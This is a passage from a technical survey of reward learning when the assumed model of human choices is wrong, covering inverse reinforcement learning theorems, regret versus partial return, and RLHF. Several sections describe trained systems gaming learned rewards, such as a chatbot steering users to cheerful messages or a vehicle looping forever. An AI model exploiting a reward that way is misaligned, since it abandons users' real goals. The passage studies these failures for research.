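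Hong and colleagues measure the reward error by the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and actual human policies. For their negative result they take the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards, so a model counts as nearly right only if it is nearly right everywhere. They prove that the reward error can still be large in any task with continuous actions, whatever the assumed model and dataset. However small a divergence is allowed, some human policy within that limit makes the squared reward error more than half the largest possible. To rule out an unlucky dataset as the cause, they require every action in the dataset to be the most probable one in its state.

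The paper's example of the construction is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is near 0, low numbers earn more reward, and if it is near 1, high numbers do. The person's $\theta$ is near 0, but the learner sees a single choice, close to 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. The person chooses as the learner assumes, except that when $\theta$ is near 0, the probability density in a tiny interval around the observed number is a billion times higher. A learner that accounted for this exception would infer the right $\theta$. If the interval is narrow enough, the total probability of choosing a number inside it stays tiny, and so does the divergence between the assumed and actual policies.

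This example is very contrived. The person's quirk has to occur exactly at the recorded action. That action is "most probable" only in the sense that the probability density peaks there. If the interval has a probability of one in a million, a dataset of a thousand choices would almost never include a number from it. Hong and colleagues concede both points. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but typical datasets could still give good results.

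### A bound on the expected error

For typical data, Hong and colleagues prove a much more encouraging theorem. It assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some constant $c > 0$. Under that assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

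The average on the right covers only the states the person visits and only the person's true reward, so errors in other states or under other rewards do not affect the bound. Because the left side is a squared distance, halving the bound on the distance requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. As in the closest-fit theorem, the learner's average loss is a fixed part plus a divergence, so moving away from the true parameters can lower the loss by at most the divergence there. The loss curves upwards from its minimum, so if the true parameters are a distance $D$ from the minimum, their loss is at least $cD^2/2$ above it. Hence $cD^2/2$ cannot exceed the divergence at the true parameters.

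Hong and colleagues explain strong log-concavity by saying that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it cannot become attractive again. The condition fails in their simple example of a three-by-three grid with a parameter between 0 and 10, where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could have a low or a high parameter, so a slight error in the model could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call the condition "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often holds for natural human biases.

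They also work out how large the divergence can be for two such biases. One is a wrong discount factor $\gamma$, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If the person uses $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The limit falls to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 400. By comparison, the random answers in the robot example produced a divergence of only 0.11 for the large job, which was enough to halve its inferred value. Hong and colleagues prove a similar limit for people with mistaken beliefs about how the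 task works, and it is just as loose when people look far ahead.

### Applying the bound to comparisons

The same assumption runs into trouble with pairwise comparisons. Suppose an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\theta$, and let $x$ be the difference between the features of two options. The curvature of the log-probability of choosing the first is

$$\nabla^2_\theta \log \sigma(\theta^\top x) = -\,\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big)\; x x^\top$$

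This curvature is zero in every direction perpendicular to $x$. A comparison of A with B constrains the difference between their rewards but gives no information about C's reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the log-likelihood of each observation curves in all directions, so no comparison model with two or more free parameters can satisfy their assumption.

The short argument for unlimited data needs a weaker condition, because it uses only the average loss. If people compare A with B and also B with C, and the learner fixes B's reward at zero, the average loss is curved in both remaining directions, the rewards of A and C. In general, the comparisons must together cover every direction in which the reward can vary. If they leave out one direction, $c$ is zero and the bound gives no information.

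Even with varied comparisons, $c$ depends on how large the differences in reward can be. The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25 when two options are equally good, 0.197 at a difference of 1, 0.0025 at a difference of 6, and 0.00005 at a difference of 10. When people choose almost unanimously, a large difference in reward leads to nearly the same choices as a very large one.

In the random-answer example, the theorem's bound is almost exact for small reward differences but weak for large ones. If the designer knows that the reward difference between a small job and doing nothing is at most 1 in either direction, the bound limits the error to 0.117, and the actual error is 0.115. If the difference between the large job and doing nothing can be as large as 6, the bound allows an error of 9.5, while the actual error is 3.1.

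The size of the model error also depends on how it is measured. Ignoring the random answers never causes an error of more than 5 percentage points, but the divergence is 0.001 at a reward difference of 1, 0.11 at 6 and 0.80 at 20, and it keeps growing as the difference increases. So by the worst-case standard of Hong and colleagues, a learner that ignores random answers has a nearly right model only if the rewards lie within a narrow range.

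### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) set two standards for the learned reward and work out exactly which modelling errors are tolerable under each. The weaker standard requires the learned and true rewards to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

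Let $f$ be the assumed rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and $g$ the rule people really follow. If the true reward is $R$, a learner with unlimited data finds some $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Every $\hat R$ that the learner could find in this way meets the chosen standard.
2. The learner would also meet the standard if people did follow $f$.
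3. People never behave in a way that is impossible under $f$.
4. The two rules differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

They prove that, if the second condition holds, $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that changes rewards only in ways the standard ignores. Robustness therefore requires people to behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function.

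The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means less noise. Under the weaker standard, this model tolerates a great deal. People may follow any rule that gives every action some chance and gives the best actions the highest probability. If a Boltzmann-rational person acts at random 10% of the time, for instance, a learner that ignores this will still find the right optimal policy.

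In the robot example, ignoring 10% random answers led to the wrong choice of jobs because the learner had to infer the value of each job separately and then add the values up, so their exact sizes mattered. That problem doesn't arise here because $Q^*$ already includes all future reward, so a person's most frequent action in each state is the best one in the long run.

Under the stricter standard, which requires the full ordering of policies to be correct, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$. The full ordering matters when the trained system cannot carry out the best policy and has to use another. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

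### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs

This tolerance depends on the learner knowing the person's discount factor and how actions lead to results. Skalse and Abate prove that for nearly any plausible behavioural model, an error in either removes the guarantee, even under the weaker standard.

Here is a version of one of their examples. A person can go straight to the end of a task, which earns 1, or take a detour through a midpoint. Two reward functions differ only in what they pay along the detour:

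| Reward function | First step of detour | Second step of detour | Value of detour at $\gamma = 0.90$ | Value of detour at $\gamma = 0.91$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Second | −9 | 11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves identically under both reward functions, because the detour is worth 0.90 either way. At 0.91, going straight is still better under the first reward function, but the detour is better under the second. Designers who learn from this person but want a system that discounts at 0.91 therefore can't determine which route it should take, even with unlimited data. With larger rewards, a smaller error in the discount factor causes the same problem. If the payments are −90 and 101, the detour is still worth 0.90 at a discount factor of 0.90, but it is better than the direct route at 0.901.

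Potential shaping turns the first reward function into the second by moving reward between earlier and later steps. These changes cancel out only at the discount factor used to calculate them.

Mistaken beliefs about chance cause a similar problem. Suppose an action leads to one of two places, and the person believes each is equally likely. A reward of 101 for the first place and −99 for the second averages 1, and so does the reverse, so the person behaves identically in both cases. If the first place actually comes up 51% of the time, the averages are 3 and −1. The action is then better than doing nothing under one reward function and worse under the other. Skalse and Abate give an example on a slippery grid, where attempts to move sometimes end in a diagonal step. Two reward functions that are equivalent on this grid become exact opposites on a grid that is not slippery.

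In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work. A year later they found that this is not guaranteed.

### Distances between reward functions

Determining whether a small modelling error causes a small reward error requires a measure of distance between reward functions. Ordinary distance is misleading because doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing which policies are better. A reward function that gives A 0.01 more reward than B is also very close to one that gives B 0.01 more than A, although maximising them leads to opposite choices.

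Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with STARC. It removes from each function whatever does not affect the ordering of policies, such as potential shaping, rescales what is left to a length of 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the results. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they order all policies identically and at distance 1 if they order them in reverse. A reward function that rates all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any that does not. When a system switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the old one, the true return it loses is at most proportional to the distance between the learned and true rewards.

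They use this measure to prove that even the slightest error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any task where actions make a difference. These theorems again cover the standard models and almost any other sensible one.

A model is robust to arbitrary small changes in a person's behaviour if and only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to noticeably different behaviour. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition. A Boltzmann-rational person whose reward favours A over B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite reward chooses A 49.75% of the time. These reward functions are as far apart as possible, but the choice rates they produce differ by only half a percentage point.

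Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that people are unlikely to be this close to indifferent about everything. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of parts that do not affect the ordering of policies. It would help to require that the part that does affect the ordering be neither very small nor very large. A continuity argument then shows that a small enough change in a Boltzmann policy produces only a small reward error.

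### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Both sets of theorems can be true because they concern different questions.

One reason is the measure of distance. A reward function that favours A by 0.01 and one that favours B by 0.01 are almost identical under Hong and colleagues' measure, but maximally different under STARC. STARC is the better guide to what a trained system will do. Hong and colleagues chose their measure partly because they expect designers to use the reward in new environments, where small disagreements could have large effects. They acknowledge that more robust measures exist.

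The other reason is the set of reward functions that the learner considers. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. In the detour example, two very different rewards fit equally well, so their theorem does not apply. But if the designers already know that going straight earns 1 and that the first step of the detour earns nothing, the only unknown is the reward for the second step. If its true value is 1 and the person discounts at 0.90, a learner that assumes 0.91 infers a reward of 0.989. Here a small modelling error causes a small reward error, as Hong and colleagues predict.

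Skalse and Abate make no such restriction, and by their definition a single bad pair of reward functions makes a model non-robust, even if the learner would do well for nearly all others. They acknowledge this and suggest considering only likely reward functions, such as simple ones. This helps only if the person's true reward is among them. A large neural network can represent both reward functions in the detour example, and which one it learns depends on details of training that these theorems don't cover.

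The pessimistic theorems therefore do not estimate how often small modelling errors cause serious harm. They do show that accuracy alone cannot guarantee a good reward, and that designers also need grounds for ruling out reward functions that would explain the same choices. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the optimistic theorem when its assumptions fail could make a "catastrophically bad inference" without noticing.

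### From behaviour to stated comparisons

Both programmes study what people do, whereas RLHF usually learns from what people say they prefer. Only some of the results carry over to RLHF.

The instability theorem of Hong and colleagues does not carry over directly to comparisons. Its construction relies on a large distortion within a tiny interval of possible actions, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers. If the model gives nearly the right choice probability for a pair, and the reward difference is bounded, the learner will infer nearly the right difference. Their positive theorem carries over for the average loss, provided the comparisons are varied enough.

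The problem of near-indifference applies equally to comparisons, since the Bradley–Terry model also turns reward differences of 0.01 and −0.01 into choice rates of 50.25% and 49.75%. Someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing from one wrong choice, but the losses can add up if a system faces the same choice thousands of times.

Larger modelling errors can reverse a clear preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers to one prompt. On average, the log-odds of people's choices favour the first two answers over the other two, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the first two a lower average reward. The second answer beats the fourth 98% of the time, which weighs heavily in an average of log-odds, but Pukdee and colleagues proved that the learner minimises divergence between choice probabilities. The preferences in this example are far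 from any Bradley–Terry model, so the example does not show that a small error could have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate's framework covers comparisons because it allows the learner's data to be anything computable from a reward function. Their theorem about mistaken beliefs is stated in this general form and applies whenever the data depend only on an action's average reward over its possible results. Regret meets this condition because it is computed entirely from the values $V^*$ and $Q^*$. A learner that assumes people choose by regret, but is even slightly wrong about the probabilities those people assign to an action's results, therefore has no guarantee of finding a reward close to the true one. The theorem does not cover partial return, which adds up the rewards a segment actually received and involves no beliefs about what might have happened.

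## Proofs comparing summed reward with quality of decisions

In the two-moves example, the learner assumes that people judge by partial return, but they actually judge by regret. Theorists have analysed this mismatch more fully than any other, and their results seem to conflict. Choices based on regret reveal more about the best behaviour than choices based on partial return, yet a learner that wrongly assumes partial return can still produce a system that behaves well.

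### Why regret identifies the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues define identifiability using an idealised dataset in which someone who follows a preference model exactly compares every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely many times. The learner assumes the same model and looks for the reward function and discount factor that fit best. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best fit has the same optimal policies as the person's own reward function and discount factor, even if the learned rewards differ from the person's.

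Regret passes this test. A segment's regret is zero if all its actions are optimal and positive otherwise, so the most preferred segments are exactly those with only optimal actions. The dataset contains every segment, so every optimal action in every state appears in these top segments, and no other action does. The top segments therefore determine all the optimal policies. A reward function that fits the choices perfectly must rank the segments in the same order, so it has the same top segments and the same optimal policies.

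The proof requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, that they choose each segment equally often when regrets are equal, and that the learner assumes the same rule. It doesn't use the logistic formula, and it also holds for someone who never makes a mistake.

### A gamble judged by its outcomes

Partial return fails the test in three settings. In the first, people choose without noise. Knox and colleagues compare a safe action, which earns 0, with a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. With a prize of 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but with a prize of 9 it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better.

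Someone who judges by partial return, without noise, prefers winning the gamble to the safe action and the safe action to losing. This is true whether the prize is 11 or 9, so even unlimited comparisons do not show whether to gamble. The change in expected return has the same weakness because it also depends on luck. Someone who judges by regret ignores how the gamble turned out. This person prefers both gambling segments to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both gambling segments when it is 9.

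Noiseless choices between outcomes reveal only an ordinal utility, which ranks the outcomes. Deciding whether to gamble requires a cardinal utility, which also measures how much better one outcome is than another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that choices with logistic noise reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. In their model, people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference between the returns. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

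The gamble shows how fragile this information can be. Under the logistic formula, people mistakenly choose the safe segment over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. A dataset of a thousand comparisons would probably contain no such mistake in either case. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, people would choose the winning segment 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller, and a learner could tell the two prizes apart from far fewer comparisons. Designers usually include noise to represent human error, and Knox and colleagues object to relying on its effect to learn rewards at all. They call it an undesirable crutch for a learner to need errors that follow one particular pattern.

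The problem also arises in tasks without chance. Suppose a vehicle can leave a road directly, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step gives −4, and the direct exit is better if each step gives −6. But people who compare single steps by partial return, without noise, prefer either detour step to the direct exit in both cases. Comparing two-step segments would resolve this example, but the same problem returns with a three-step detour if each step gives −3 in one case and −4 in the other. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

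### Tasks that can end early or late

The second failure occurs even without noise. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step raises the partial return of a segment with $n$ steps by $cn$. If both segments in a pair have the same length, the increases cancel and the predicted choices stay the same, so these comparisons cannot determine $c$.

Adding a constant to the reward for each step is harmless if every way of carrying out the task takes the same number of steps, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. But if the system can influence when the task ends, the constant can change which policy is best. In the grid task, each move earns −1, so the vehicle should reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 makes each move earn +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same choices for every pair of equally long segments.

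In practice, factors other than the comparisons determine the constant. Knox and colleagues list several methods from earlier research, such as normalising the learned rewards, limiting their range or penalising large values. Many researchers also make every task run for a fixed time. Knox and colleagues criticise the papers for not discussing what these choices assume about people's goals.

They propose a stopgap that uses an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the system enters when the task ends and never leaves. The learner fixes the reward there at 0, and the dataset includes some segments that reach it before their last step. Suppose one two-step segment shows the vehicle reaching the goal in one move and then staying in the absorbing state, while another shows two moves on the open road. With a reward of −1 per move, their partial returns are −1 and −2, so people would choose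 the first 73% of the time. With +1 per move, they would choose it 27% of the time, so the comparison now distinguishes the two reward functions.

The fix assumes that people see no value in what happens after the task, an assumption that does not come from the comparisons. Someone who thinks that finishing a delivery frees the van for another one may judge differently.

Skalse and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about partial return, proving that noisy comparisons determine the reward for every possible step exactly. But their dataset includes comparisons between segments of different lengths, including empty ones. An empty segment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of choosing a single step over it determine that step's reward, including any additive constant. They also assume that the reward is 0 after a task ends and that the discount factor is known.

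### Single steps and an unknown discount factor

The discount factor matters in the third setting. Each segment there has only one step, so its partial return is just the reward for that step. Because discounting applies only to later rewards, it doesn't affect people's choices.

Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now, or 0 now and 2 at the next step. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, where it is worth 1.8, but worse with a discount factor of 0.4, where it is worth 0.8. One-step comparisons by partial return can show how the three rewards differ, but their results are the same for both discount factors.

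Regret includes the discounted future even in a one-step segment. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the reward immediately has a regret of 0.8, so people prefer the waiting step 69% of the time. With a factor of 0.4, waiting has a regret of 0.2, and they prefer it only 45% of the time. A designer who knows the person's discount factor can avoid the problem by giving that factor to the learner. But psychologists and economists have found that people do not usually discount by a constant factor per step, as Knox and colleagues point out.

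### Informative choices and accurate descriptions

These results all assume that the preference model being tested generated the choices. Knox and colleagues call this kind of analysis normative because it concerns how one would want people to choose in order to learn from them, whereas a descriptive analysis measures how people do choose. In their work, regret did better than partial return in the normative analysis and also predicted human choices more accurately, but a model could do well in one analysis and badly in the other.

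Designers need the learner to assume a model that describes the people who gave the answers. Assuming a more informative model does not add information to the data. Suppose people judge the gamble by its outcomes, without noise, while the learner assumes they judge by regret. Under the regret model, people would treat winning and losing gambles alike, but these people always choose the winning segment over the safe one and the safe one over the losing one. If both comparisons are equally common, the learner infers that gambling and playing safe are equally good, whether the prize is 11 or 9. If the dataset has more comparisons with winning segments, it infers that gambling is better.

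When designers decide how to instruct people or phrase the question, they can sensibly aim for an informative model, for example by asking which decision was wiser instead of which result was better. People can follow that instruction only if they know enough about the task, which is why *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, but that their preference can reverse if they imagine a worse continuation. The identifiability theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that people know the true regret.

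Whether choices based on regret or partial return are more informative also depends on what the designer wants to learn. Regret determines the best behaviour in the current task, but it depends only on the average reward of each action. Reward functions with the same averages can make opposite choices optimal once the odds change, as in the earlier example of mistaken beliefs about chance. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data depend only on action values such as $Q^*$, and rewards can depend on where an action leads, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently. In their idealised dataset, noisy choices based on partial return determine each outcome's reward, so what is learned carries over to new environments. Regret therefore loses much of its theoretical advantage for designers who want to reuse a reward function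 elsewhere.

### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* derives what a learner infers when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. The two models differ only in the quantity they sum over steps, so the learner finds the optimal advantages and treats them as rewards.

In the two-moves example, the vehicle starts at a value of −5. A move towards the goal earns −1 and leads to a square with a value of −4, for a total of −5, so its advantage is 0. A move away earns −1 and leads to a square with a value of −6, for a total of −7, so its advantage is −2. The learned reward is therefore 0 for moves towards the goal and −2 for moves away, although every move really earns −1. The two segments then have partial returns of 0 and −4, which reproduces the observed 98% preference.

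A system trained on this wrong reward still drives to the goal. The reason is a simple theorem about any reward function whose highest value in every state is 0:

1. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a return above 0.
2. Every state offers an action with a reward of 0, so a policy that always takes such actions has a return of exactly 0.
3. Every state therefore has an optimal value of 0, and the future adds nothing to the comparison between actions.
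4. The best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

The exact optimal advantage meets the condition because it is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. So the actions that maximise the mistaken reward are also best under the true reward. This holds for any discount factor used in training, which removes the third problem with partial return.

The optimal advantage is also an instance of potential shaping. A 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified the optimal value $V^*$ as an especially useful potential. Without discounting, shaping with $V^*$ adds the value of the next state to each reward and subtracts the value of the current one. For the vehicle, the reward for a move towards the goal becomes −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and the reward for a move away becomes −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. The immediate reward then contains all the information about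 the future needed to choose an action, so trial-and-error learning can be faster than with the true reward.

But the shaped reward encodes the layout of one map. Suppose a tunnel opens behind the vehicle after learning and shortens the trip from five moves to three. The first two of these moves lead away from the old route to the goal. Under the true reward, a system that knows about the tunnel would take it, because −3 is better than −5. Under the learned reward, the two moves away still total −4 and driving forwards still gets 0, so the system will keep to the longer route unless the learned reward happens to assign a large positive value to the tunnel.

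### When the advantage is only approximate

The theorem requires the highest reward in every state to be 0, but the comparisons do not guarantee this. When the compared segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predicted choices, so rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 for the two kinds of move fit the choices as well as 0 and −2. On a straight road, a vehicle with the first pair of rewards gains 1 each time it drives one square forwards and one square back. Driving straight to the goal earns only 7.5 in total, so the vehicle earns more by going back and forth forever.

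The paper's explanation is based on such loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a task without discounting or chance, the system avoids ending the task if any loop has a positive total under the learned reward. If every loop has a negative total, the system tries to end the task, which is a mistake when the task should continue indefinitely. This rule correctly predicted 73 of the 75 simulated runs in which treating the advantage as reward changed the outcome.

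The remedy is again to include segments that continue into the absorbing state, with its reward fixed at 0. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between a final good move followed by a step in the absorbing state and two good moves on the open road, because both segments have zero regret. If the learner gives every good move a reward of $x$, it can fit this indifference only if $x + 0 = x + x$, which makes $x$ equal to 0. With limited data, the highest learned rewards move towards 0 without all reaching it. An arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task can remain, and the paper warns designers not to rely on the method blindly.

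One could also force the condition to hold by subtracting the highest learned reward in each state from all the rewards there. The paper advises against this because it could do harm if people had actually chosen by partial return. In the earlier example, a system could take 1 now, or 0 now and 2 later. The subtraction would turn the immediate 1 into 0, the waiting step into −1 and the later 2 into 0. The system would then take the immediate reward even without discounting, although waiting is worth twice as much.

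Designers who are confident that people choose by regret can more simply treat the learned function as an advantage and have the system act greedily, taking the action with the highest learned value in each state. Adding a constant does not change which action has the highest value, so the problem of loops disappears. The designers also skip a stage of training, since the system no longer needs to work out the long-term consequences of its actions. The paper gives both as reasons to prefer this method.

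Greedy action has a cost that appears when the assumption is wrong in the other direction:

| How people choose | Learned reward towards / away from the goal | System that plans ahead | System that acts greedily |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | −1 / −1 | Drives to the goal | Has no basis for choosing a direction |
| By regret | 0 / −2 | Drives to the goal | Drives to the goal |

If the learner has determined the constant correctly, as the table assumes, planning ahead works whether people choose by partial return or by regret, while acting greedily works only if they choose by regret. The paper's preprint describes this as an advantage of assuming partial return, and it may help explain why the assumption has worked so well in practice.

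### Single answers from a language model

When developers train a language model on comparisons between single answers, each segment has only one step, because the user does not respond while the model writes its answer piece by piece. If the exchange ends with the answer, the two preference models predict the same preferences, because an answer's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best possible answer, and the amount subtracted is the same for both answers being compared.

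Chatbot conversations usually continue after an answer, but under the partial return reading, the learned score is the reward for that one answer, and developers train the model to maximise it as though nothing followed. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* criticises as an unexplained choice. If annotators instead judge by regret, the score is an optimal advantage that already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is the right policy for the whole conversation, with no need for a discount factor of 0. The data, loss and training procedure are the same under both readings, so developers may have been maximising an optimal advantage without knowing it.

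### Conversations with many turns

The same procedure gives different results depending on which reading is true. Suppose a user makes a vague request. Guessing what the user means gives an answer worth 0.5 and ends the conversation. Asking a clarifying question is worth nothing in itself but leads to an answer worth 1. Annotators who judge by partial return choose the guess 62% of the time, and a chatbot trained on their choices learns to guess. Annotators who judge by regret choose the question 62% of the time, which trains the chatbot to ask.

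Some evidence suggests that annotators, or the models trained on their choices, look ahead too little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites earlier findings that systems trained on rewards for the next turn favour that turn at the expense of the conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that preference labels that account for the following turn teach this skill better than standard labels do. Accurate judgements of regret would already account for that turn, so neither result fits well with the view that preferences reflect regret.

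Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that training a chatbot on one turn at a time improves the whole conversation if the score for each answer is its expected return under the chatbot's current policy. If the score were $Q^*$, the expected return with optimal decisions afterwards, one round of ideal training would produce an optimal policy. The optimal advantage would give the same result, because it ranks the answers to any one prompt in the same order. Jiang and colleagues estimate the scores from the outcomes of logged conversations, so annotators do not need to predict anything.

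Adding up the learned scores over several turns creates another problem. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data leave undetermined a constant that is added to every score for that prompt. Kim and colleagues note that a term of this kind drops out of one-step problems but affects the evaluation of intermediate steps in longer ones. Suppose a reward model scores all replies to cheerful messages 3 points higher than replies to complaints. This does not affect the choice between two replies to the same message, but a chatbot trained on the total would earn more reward by steering users towards cheerful messages, even if that left their problems unsolved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* trained a chatbot on the average score across turns and found the reward model still easy to exploit. Some of the ways it was exploited also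 appeared in single-turn training, so the undetermined constants were probably not the only cause.

Annotators could instead compare stretches of several turns, in which case the two preference models lead to different algorithms. With a discount factor of 0, partial return would count only the first answer in each stretch, while regret adds up the advantages of all the answers. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Shani and colleagues that learns the long-term effect of each answer from preferences between whole conversations. Even for whole conversations with the same opening, partial return and regret can disagree, because users' replies involve chance. A poor answer can score well under partial return if the conversation goes well only because the user happens to be patient.

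## Simulations in which the mismatch is known

The proofs show what can go wrong, but seldom how often or how badly. Simulations provide some of that information. An experimenter writes down a true reward function, programs a simulated person to act or choose by one rule, and programs the learner to assume a different rule. The learner infers the reward from the simulated person's behaviour alone. The experimenter then compares the learned reward with the true one, or trains a system on the learned reward and measures how much true reward it earns.

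Neither comparison is possible with real people, because nobody can look up their reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that questioning people doesn't solve this, since inferring a reward from their answers already requires assumptions about their biases. Experimenters also can't assign a bias to a volunteer, who already has a mixture of them. Simulation avoids both problems, but it shows only how a bias would affect the learner, not whether anyone has that bias.

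### Biases of increasing size

Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic theorem by starting with a simulated person who behaved exactly as the learner assumed, then increasing a bias step by step. Their first tasks used three small grids. The person could stop at a nearby waypoint or head for a more distant goal, risking lava squares that gave no reward and could not be escaped. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The reward was 1 at the waypoint and 3 at the goal, and the learner had to infer only the goal's reward.

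The simulated people had one of two biases. A person with an illusion of control underestimates how often moves go astray, and so heads for the goal even when the waypoint is the wiser choice. The learner therefore overestimates the goal's value. A myopic person discounts the future too heavily and settles for the waypoint, which leads the learner to underestimate the goal's value. In both cases, the squared error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour, as the theorem predicts. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. On one grid, the same misjudgement of risk changed behaviour more than on the others, and the reward error was larger there too.

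The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the thrusters push sideways and tended to fall short of the pad. Another had stopped training early and still flew poorly. Again, reward errors were small when divergences were small.

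To get a more realistic bias, Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers used the trained policy as the simulated person and gave the learner models of that person ranging from near-perfect flying to an exact match with the policy. The reward error shrank as the model got closer to the policy.

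This evidence is encouraging but limited in two ways. First, mixing the right model into the wrong one corrects every mistake at once, while researchers improving a model of people usually fix one bias and leave others. Biases can offset each other, so fixing only one could increase the error. On the grids, for example, myopia lowers the goal's inferred reward and the illusion of control raises it. Second, each experiment left only one number unknown. As the detour example showed, small modelling errors are most dangerous when very different reward functions explain the same behaviour, and a learner that only has to locate a landing pad has few such reward functions to choose between.

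### Biases that reveal more than perfect decisions

Chan and colleagues studied a wider range of biases, and began with a learner that knows the person's bias exactly. They represented each bias as a change to the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value for an ideal planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
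|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities $P$ | Chance plays too small a role, or good outcomes seem too likely | Illusion of control, optimism |
| Reward $r$ | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses count for more | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Only the best moment counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Later rewards count for too little | Myopia |

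The first test used 20 randomly generated tasks with 64 candidate reward functions each. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each candidate. Every type of bias except the distortion of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner identified the reward better from the biased person than from a perfect planner.

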